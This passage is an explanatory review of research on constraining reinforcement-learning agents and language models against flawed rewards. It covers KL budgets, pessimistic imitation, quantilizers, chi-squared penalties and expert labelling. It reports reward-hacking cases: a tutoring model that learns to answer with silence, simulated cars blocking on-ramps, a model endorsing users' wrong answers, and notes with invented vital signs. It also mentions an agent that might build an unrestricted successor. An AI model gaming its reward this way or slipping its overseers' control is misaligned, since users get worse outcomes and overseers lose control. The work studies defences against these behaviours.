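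The more the teacher optimised its reward, the worse and simpler its behaviour became. The results come from three runs at 20 nats and three at 10. A fourth run at 10 nats earned much less reward, and Cohen and colleagues discarded it as insufficiently optimised.

They then doubled the length of the conversation to 512 tokens and kept the total budgets the same, which halved the average divergence per token. Even so, the teacher's share of empty responses stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20. The longer 20-nat conversations had the same average divergence as the shorter 10-nat ones, 0.039 nats per token, but their larger total budget was enough to firmly establish the pattern of empty responses. Once a policy has used the divergence needed for such a switch, further text lowers the average without returning the policy to the base model's behaviour. Cohen and colleagues therefore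 advise developers to think in terms of total divergence.

It is harder to establish whether the base model is a worse guide here than real teachers would be. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations (about e^10) has a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. They infer that the 10-nat teacher is more than 10 nats from the people who produced the data. But the figure of 22,000 applies to a policy that behaves this way every time. A policy that did so in half of its conversations could stay within 10 nats of a source that did so in only one in 2 billion. The inference is still reasonable, but it rests on a guess about how often this behaviour occurs in the data, which nobody counted.

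### How far the argument reaches

The experiment supports part of the theory. The base model gave some probability to silence, a simple behaviour that a good teacher would avoid, and the agent learned to do it more often. But the theorem also relies on near-optimal policies being simple because a short program can search for them. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that silence is simple for a more ordinary reason, so the experiment doesn't test that step.

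The experiment also does not separate the effects of a flawed imitation from those of a flawed reward. Rewarding each reply, including empty ones, would favour silence under any base policy that allowed it. A run constrained to stay close to the real distribution of teachers would show how much the imitation contributed, but nobody can compute that distribution.

The optimiser was also weak, because the trainable policy was a single layer on top of Mixtral's internal activations. A stronger optimiser might find strategies that are more harmful or have a smaller KL divergence from the base policy. The theorem is about an agent that can search through policies with a model of the world, not one that learns only from its own samples. A strategy with a base probability of 2^−200 satisfies a KL bound of 139 nats, but an agent learning only from its own samples would essentially never find it unless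 smaller steps towards it also earned reward.

The size of the constant d also matters. Cohen and colleagues call it small because it covers the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. But such code could easily take a few hundred bits, and 300 bits is 208 nats. The theorem therefore has little bearing on a 10-nat budget for an agent's entire lifetime. It is more relevant to a limit of 10 nats per response, because the total exceeds 208 nats after 21 responses.

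No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and a neural network may rule out behaviour that this ideal predictor would treat as possible. Cohen and colleagues answer that the ideal represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should worry anyone whose models are becoming more careful and open-minded. Their argument is a good reason to reject the assumption that a better predictor makes a safer base policy, but it doesn't estimate the risk from any existing model.

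In a LessWrong forum discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, one reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a classifier fail. The reader suggested applying the constraint at several scales, so that both the individual tokens and a summary of the conversation would have to look normal. A summary can't diverge more than the text it summarises, so a second limit of 10 nats on the summary would change nothing. By the reasoning behind the rare-act bound, a limit of 0.006 nats might help if the base model rarely produced conversations with a summary like the silent teacher's.

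### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to keep the KL constraint but change the imitator. They use the pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all its models of the demonstrator, so odd behaviour remains possible if even one model assigns it some probability. The pessimistic imitator uses the lowest of these probabilities instead.

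It first ranks its models by posterior weight, and keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. For each action, it then uses the smallest probability that any of the kept models gives:

ν(a) = min over kept models of ν′(a).

If the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator for help with the remaining probability. For example, if one model assigns probability 0.7 to the demonstrator turning left and 0.3 to turning right, and another assigns 0.5 to each, the imitator turns left with probability 0.5, right with probability 0.3, and asks for help with probability 0.2.

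The guarantee assumes that the true demonstrator τ is among the models, with some prior weight w. If α is below δ·w, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true model is always among those kept. In that case, no action has a higher probability under ν than under τ, and lowering the probabilities in the second argument can only raise the divergence:

KL(π‖ν) ≥ KL(π‖τ).

Every policy within K nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within K nats of the demonstrator. This closes the gap left by the triangle inequality, and the rare-act bound applies to the demonstrator's own probabilities. If the demonstrator would never perform an act, a policy with finite divergence from ν can't perform it either, however new the situation or simple the act.

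If the imitator sometimes asks for help instead of acting, the agent needs that option too, and must sometimes use it to stay close to the imitator. Suppose the imitator would ask for help 20% of the time at some step. Its action probabilities then add up to 0.8, and an agent that always acts diverges from it by at least log(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, at that step alone. If the imitator gives every action probability zero, any action has infinite divergence.

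Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests for help become rarer over time. Writing θ_t for the probability of asking at step t, and A for the number of actions, they show that

E[ Σ_t θ_t³ ] ≤ A · (24/w + 12) / α³.

The requests may never stop even if the sum of cubes is finite, since the total number in T steps could still grow almost as fast as T^(2/3).

In their toy example, an imitator takes over restaurant recommendations from a travel agent with three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and a client quits if the recommendations clearly don't follow the client's preferred pattern. With about half a million models of the agent's habits and α = 10^−14, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average in 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. No client quit in 20 runs. The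 design worked well here, but the theorem's guarantee on requests was far too weak to predict this. If all the models start with equal weight, its limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10^50.

Choosing α is also difficult, because the right value depends on the prior weight of a demonstrator whom nobody has modelled exactly. If α is too large, the true model may be excluded, and if it is too small, many models are kept and the imitator queries the demonstrator often. For real demonstrators, the true model may not be among the candidates. Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to build this imitator at the scale of a language model. An ensemble of trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities.

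### Two ways of deferring

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give a related method that needs only a few existing models. It draws an answer from one of k models at random and computes the answer's probability under each of the k models. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these values divided by the average of all k. Otherwise it tries again, and it gives up after R rejections. For any set of unsafe answers, the chance that the method returns one is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models.

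If three of five models each produce something unsafe once in a million answers, ten attempts keep the combined risk below one in 100,000, whatever the other two models do. This holds even if nobody knows which three are safe or has defined "unsafe". But the models may rarely agree. Suppose we average the s lowest probabilities for each answer and sum these averages over all answers. If the total is 0.1, the method returns no answer 35% of the time with ten attempts, and if it is 0.001, 99% of the time. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little.

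Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use an open-minded predictor's uncertainty to make an agent cautious. Their agent maximises reward without a KL constraint. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L. An argument much like the proof above shows that when something simple and new happens, the predictor still assigns some probability to a run of these low rewards. The predicted value then drops, and once it reaches −1 the agent hands control to a trusted mentor.

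Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the maximising part of the agent never triggers an event N before a mentor has done so if L is at least 2^(ℓ(N) + C), for some constant C. Each additional bit in the description of N doubles the L required, which also doubles their limit on the expected number of these handovers, since that limit is proportional to L. For an event that takes 100 bits to describe, the guarantee requires an L of more than 10^30. Like the pessimistic imitator, the ideal agent isn't computable, and it avoids beneficial novelty as well as harmful novelty. They also note that the agent might build a successor without these restrictions, and that a mentor who took over might be unable to stop it.

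A reader in the LessWrong discussion objected that imitation works as a safety plan only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another replied that people can often recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even when the steps towards it are unlike anything a person would do. Cohen and colleagues concede that their method limits what an agent can achieve, but expect it to allow somewhat better than human performance. The rare-act bound partly supports this, because it also applies to good acts. If the demonstrator has a brilliant idea once in a million attempts, a budget of 10 nats lets the agent have it up to 76% of the time, but no budget lets the agent have an idea that the demonstrator would never have.

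## Would a different constraint protect better?

A KL budget limits rare acts only loosely because the divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π0, which is only 13.8 for an answer that becomes a million times as likely. Other constraints limit the ratio itself, either on average or for every output. The table shows the highest probability that a rare act can reach under limits of comparable size:

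| Base probability | KL at most 10 nats | Average ratio at most e^10 | Every ratio at most e^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 76% | 15% | 2.2% |
| 1 in a billion | 52% | 0.5% | 0.002% |

The average ratio, like the KL divergence, is taken over the new policy's own outputs. A limit on the largest ratio also limits the average ratio, which in turn limits the KL divergence. If no ratio exceeds e^10, neither does the average, and if the average ratio is at most e^10, the average log-ratio, which is the KL divergence, is at most 10.

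### Capping every ratio

Suppose a policy makes no output more than c times as likely as the base policy does. Let h(y) be the harm that output y causes, which is zero or positive. Then

Σ π(y) · h(y) ≤ c · Σ π0(y) · h(y),

so the policy's expected harm is at most c times the base policy's. This holds however wrong the reward is, and the developer doesn't need to know which outputs are harmful.

The policy with the highest reward under such a cap is a quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines it as a policy that samples from the top fraction q of the base policy's outputs, ranked by reward, in their base proportions. Each remaining output becomes 1/q times as likely, so q = 0.1 corresponds to a cap of 10 and a divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. This maximizes reward because the best outputs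 get all the probability that the cap allows. If q equals the base policy's share of top-scoring outputs, the quantilizer is the filtered policy.

*New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. If human traders do $1,000 of damage a day on average, a 0.1-quantilizer of their behaviour does at most $10,000 a day on average.

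Taylor also proved that no policy earns more reward than a quantilizer with the same guaranteed limit on expected harm. Any policy has an output whose probability it raises by the largest factor, c, relative to the base policy. If all of the base policy's expected harm comes from that output, the policy does exactly c times as much expected harm. Its guarantee is therefore no better than that of a quantilizer with q = 1/c, which earns at least as much reward.

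For normally distributed rewards, the cap reduces performance only slightly. A 0.1-quantilizer gains 1.8 standard deviations, compared with 2.1 for the tilted policy at the same divergence. With a cap of e^10, the quantilizer gains 4.1 and the tilted policy 4.5. Best-of-n has a similar bound on harm, since it never makes an output more than n times as likely, but best-of-10 gains only 1.5. The cap reduces performance far more when the best outputs are very rare, because a cap of e^10 limits a one-in-a-million discovery to a probability of 2.2%, just as it limits a one-in-a-million disaster.

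The guarantee fails if unmeasured benefits can offset unmeasured harms. Suppose half of the demonstrated actions do 100 units of good that the reward doesn't measure, and the other half do 100 units of harm. The average is zero, but a 0.5-quantilizer might keep only the harmful half. Carey proves that if unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If they can be arbitrarily good but only moderately bad, either imitation or full optimisation has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

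The cap also has to cover a whole episode, because a cap of 10 on each of six decisions lets some sequences become a million times as likely. Even then, a cap doesn't solve the problem of a base policy that only imitates people. In their theorem about new situations, Cohen and colleagues limit log(π/π0) for every sequence of actions, not just on average, so the near-maximal policy they construct also satisfies a ratio cap of the same size.

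Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. A hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise this fell over. A car that earned reward for being far to the right stayed on a hill instead of driving to the finish. In a pinball game, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it kept scoring. The quantilizers were networks trained to imitate the top-scoring fraction of human demonstrations, and they beat the reward maximisers on all three tasks.

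Quantilizers compared less favourably with ordinary imitation. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer clearly beat imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to Pinball. A trained network only approximates the top fraction of demonstrations, so it may not satisfy the cap exactly.

### Penalising the average ratio

Write C for the average ratio E_π[π/π0]. The chi-squared divergence is C − 1, or half of that in some papers. Penalising it is a compromise between KL and a hard cap, and there is a statistical reason for choosing it. A reward model's errors on the base policy's outputs are usually small, and C determines how large they can become under the new policy. Writing e(y) for the error, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

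E_π[|e|] = E_0[ (π/π0) · |e| ] ≤ √( C · E_0[e²] ).

For example, suppose the reward model overrates one answer in a million by 100 points and is right about all others. Its root-mean-square error on base samples is then 0.1. A policy with C = 100 can give the overrated answer at most 1% of the time, for an average error of 1, while a policy within 10 nats of the base policy can give it 76% of the time, for an average error of 76.

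Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, turn this into a training method. To see what a chi-squared penalty does to the optimal policy, take β · (C − 1)/2 as the penalty and set the derivative of the penalised score to zero. The result is

π(y) = π0(y) · max( 0, 1 + (r(y) − λ)/β ),

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The ratio now grows linearly with the reward, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. Answers with a low enough reward get probability zero, and then the policy no longer reveals how bad their rewards were. This would break DPO, which recovers rewards from the policy. Huang and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty with the same β, so that the optimal policy satisfies

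β · [ π(y)/π0(y) + log( π(y)/π0(y) ) ] = r(y) − Z,

where the constant Z again makes the probabilities sum to one. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the ratio can't exceed roughly 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under a KL penalty alone. In the earlier example of the one-in-a-million trick, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raised the trick's share of answers from 2% to 99.8% under a KL penalty. Under the combined penalty, the share rises only from about 9 in a million to 18 in a million. This removes the extreme sensitivity to β, but it would hold back a rare good answer just as firmly.

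Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Wherever the DPO loss has log(π/π0), χPO has π/π0 + log(π/π0), and it also clips the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards. With n comparisons, the learned policy falls short of any other policy π\* by at most about

V · exp(2R) · √( C\* · log(N/δ) / n ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here C\* is the average ratio for π\*, N is the number of policies that the network can represent, and V limits the differences between implicit rewards. The result matters because of what the bound leaves out. It depends on how well the base policy's samples cover π\*, and not on how badly they cover every other policy. DPO has no such guarantee, since a policy that the data hardly cover can look good by mistake and win. Huang and colleagues also show that adding a supervised term to the DPO loss, a common remedy, doesn't provide the guarantee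 in general.

The guarantee is weak in absolute terms. It includes a factor of exp(2R), which comes from the standard model of preferences and is about 7.4 when the maximum reward R is 1 but about 22,000 when R is 5. The right β also depends on C\*, which nobody knows in advance. If β is chosen without knowing C\*, the bound scales with C\* instead of its square root.

### Which heavy tails each constraint withstands

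As an earlier section showed, an error with a tail heavier than exponential lets a policy earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence. Limits on the ratio protect against heavier tails. Under a chi-squared limit, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy can raise the average error by at most √(C − 1) times the error's standard deviation under the base policy, so the limit fails only if the error's variance is infinite. A ratio cap of c keeps the average of a positive error to at most c times its average under the base policy, so the cap fails only if that base average is infinite.

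Kwa and colleagues suggest a ratio cap as a remedy for heavy-tailed errors, because the true reward still rises under it. The gain shrinks as the cap loosens. With the earlier Pareto error and a standard normal true reward, a 0.1-quantilizer raises the true reward by about 0.7. With q = 1/400, the gain is about 0.1, and with q = 1/40,000 it is about 0.01. Under a loose cap, the true reward therefore still rises, but nearly all of the optimisation goes into increasing the error. The earlier experiment by Zhang, Li and colleagues on a heavy-tailed proxy is consistent with the benefit of limiting large ratios.

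### Total variation

Some alternatives are no better than KL. A limit of 0.1 on the total variation distance lets a policy move up to 10 percentage points of probability from any outputs to any others. The policy maximizes expected reward by moving that probability from the worst outputs to the best one. In the example with a poor, a decent and an excellent answer, the probabilities change from 90%, 9% and 1% to 80%, 9% and 11%. The decent answer gains no probability because moving it to the excellent answer yields more reward for the same total variation distance.

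Cohen and colleagues prove that, for sequences of actions under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely than under the base policy are those that maximise the expected score. If the developer fears score maximisation, the limit permits the wrong changes. This is true even when the base policy is the trusted policy itself, so the probability of an act that the trusted people would never perform can rise from 0 to 10%. A limit on KL or chi-squared divergence would exclude that act, because either divergence would be infinite, and a ratio cap would exclude it too.

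### Constraining the states an agent reaches

The constraints discussed so far compare outputs or actions. For an agent that acts over many steps, a small change in one action can affect everything that follows. Suppose a delivery robot takes a wrong turn onto a motorway once in 1,000 trips, and training raises this to one in 10. The divergence at that junction is 0.37 nats. Averaged over 1,000 steps, it is only 0.0004 nats per step, yet the robot now spends 100 times as much time on the motorway.

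*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes penalising changes in the occupancy measure, the share of time a policy spends in each state or state-action pair. It compares this with the usual penalty on actions, which it formulates as an average per step. A budget for the whole episode would count the full 0.37 nats in the robot example. It would also limit changes in the states the agent reaches, but changes in action that don't affect those states would still use up some of the budget.

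Their theoretical case starts from a definition of a reasonable proxy: over the states and actions that the base policy visits, its correlation r with the true reward is positive. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and call them P (proxy) and T (true). Then

P = r · T + √(1 − r²) · E,

where E is an error that is uncorrelated with T and also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. No policy can raise the average of E by more than √(C − 1), where C is now the average ratio between the two policies' occupancy measures. Solving for T gives their main theorem,

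gain in T ≥ [ gain in P − √( (1 − r²) · (C − 1) ) ] / r.

With r = 0.8 and C = 2, a policy that raises the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations must raise the true reward by at least 0.375 standard deviations. With r = 0.3, the same policy is not guaranteed any gain. Unlike the results on independent errors, the theorem assumes nothing about tails beyond finite variance, and it lets the error depend on the true reward in any way that keeps the correlation r positive. A developer can compute the right-hand side after training, but must first estimate r, which requires true rewards for a sample of the base policy's behaviour.

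Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five environments where maximising the proxy does serious damage. In a traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short commutes. With unconstrained training, the automated cars learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, which keeps the traffic already there moving fast. In a simulated insulin pump, the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health, and in a pandemic simulation, the proxy omits the political consequences of policy. In a small grid world, a robot that should water tomatoes can instead stand in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The last test used a language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward.

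Occupancy measures are hard to compute, so they trained a second network to tell the two policies' states apart and derived the penalty from its output. The table shows the median true reward over five runs with the best penalty coefficient for each method (traffic and glucose in thousands):

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
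| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

Each of these penalties prevented the collapse. In the glucose task, an action penalty did not improve on the base policy, while a penalty on states and actions closed most of the gap to an agent trained on the true reward, which scored −43.4. The type of divergence mattered much less in that task than what the penalty covered, but it mattered more in the tomato world. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on states alone gave the best result, −10.24. For the language model, the advantage of chi-squared over KL was smaller than the variation between KL runs.

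The language-model column has no separate results for state penalties because a single response to a prompt counts as one action, which makes the state and action penalties the same. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. Choosing the best coefficient required the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have, although performance varied less with the coefficient under the state penalties.

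Applying the KL penalty to a different distribution doesn't remove the weakness of KL itself. Kwa and colleagues replied that a KL penalty on states still fails if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, because their construction works for any probability distribution, including one over states.

### Hedging against errors in the reward

Another approach keeps the constraint and changes the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) assumes that, for each prompt, the errors in the proxy reward add up to at most δ over all responses. A standard robust method would choose the policy with the best worst-case reward. Under this assumption, that means maximising the average proxy reward minus δ times the probability of the most likely response. The penalty is the same whether that response scores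 well or badly, so the method spreads probability with little regard to the proxy's ranking.

Wang and colleagues instead minimise the worst-case regret, the difference between what the policy earns and what the best policy for the same reward would have earned. For a given policy, the worst error puts all of δ on one response, the one for which r(y) − δ · π(y) is highest. A response is therefore a threat if it scores well but has little probability. The optimal policy gives every response except the best one a probability of

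max( 0, r(y) − t ) / δ,

and the best response receives the rest. The threshold t falls as δ grows. With three answers that score 0, 1 and 2, the policy always gives the best answer if δ is 1 or less. At δ = 2, the probabilities are 0%, 25% and 75%, and at δ = 5 they are 13%, 33% and 53%.

The base policy doesn't appear in this formula. As δ grows, the optimum approaches a uniform distribution over all possible responses, and for a language model nearly all of these are gibberish. The practical algorithm avoids this because it learns only from its own samples. It runs GRPO and adds to each sampled response's proxy reward a bonus based on the response's score and probability. The KL divergence from the base policy has the new role of increasing δ, so the algorithm relies less on the proxy the further the policy has moved.

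They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model against one reward model and measured true reward with a larger reward model that agreed with the first on 86% of comparisons. The best true reward during training, averaged over five runs, was 1.43 with the new method, 1.27 with GRPO, 1.20 with PPO and 0.79 with the standard robust method. The new method peaked at a KL divergence of 32 nats and GRPO at 39. A simpler version, with a fixed δ and the whole bonus on one response, reached only 1.17, so the benefit depends on details of the implementation. The training loss had no KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would beat a well-chosen penalty. Their theorem that regret is a better target than worst-case reward assumes that the proxy ranks all responses correctly, and plain maximisation would do no harm in that case either.

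### Choosing which outputs to check

If a developer can afford a few expert labels, the errors can be corrected before training. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask which outputs the experts should label. They keep the KL penalty and assume that training reaches the tilted policy. Let j be the score from a cheap automated judge, h the experts' score and r the judge's score after correction. If the labelled outputs come from a distribution ρ, the final policy's shortfall in penalised score under h is at most

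(1/2β) · M_ρ · Var_ρ(h − r).

The variance measures the error that remains on outputs like the labelled ones. M_ρ is the largest factor by which an output can be more likely under a tilted policy than under ρ, across all tilted policies for rewards between r and h. If ρ is the base policy, M_ρ can be very large, because training may make a rare, overrated output common.

Nobody knows h in advance, so they consider every reward within a certain distance of j. For each output, they take the highest probability that any of the corresponding tilted policies gives it, then rescale these values to sum to one. This "envelope" has the smallest worst-case M_ρ. It depends only on π_j, the policy trained on the uncorrected judge, and shifts probability towards that policy's rarer outputs. Suppose π_j gives one of two answers 2% of the time, β is 0.25 and the judge's error can differ by up to 1 between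 the answers. The rare answer then makes up about 35% of the envelope. One can sample from the envelope by drawing outputs from π_j and discarding some of the more probable ones.

A test on trivia questions isolates the effect of how answers are sampled for labelling. A 27-billion-parameter model answered after a user had suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model's error rate was 3.1% before tilting and 37.7% after tilting by the judge's score at β = 0.25. With 256 labels on answers sampled from the base model, the error rate was still above 33%, because those answers were nearly always correct and revealed little about the judge's mistake. With 256 labels on answers sampled from the envelope, it fell to 2.1%. Labelling every possible answer at least once took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base model.

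The second experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. A judge scored the notes for completeness and gave credit for vital signs, even invented ones. A stronger language model, in place of a physician, labelled eight notes, and another model used these labels to rewrite the judge's instructions. Training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8% when the eight notes came from the base model, but lowered it to 1.0% when they came from the envelope. The stronger model rated the quality of the notes at 0.651 before training, 0.563 after training with base-model labels, and 0.658 after training with envelope labels. Envelope sampling thus prevented the damage, but training on the corrected judge hardly improved the notes.

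It is less clear how much the envelope adds to simply labelling samples from π_j. Dandapanthula and colleagues found the reweighting necessary when the judge overrates several kinds of bad output to different degrees. For long texts, however, their formula barely changes the weights. Each note has a minuscule probability under π_j, so all notes receive almost the same weight unless the assumed error is hundreds of times larger than β. The clinical result therefore mainly supports checking what a policy produces after it has learned to exploit the judge, as developers do when they retrain a reward model between rounds of training.
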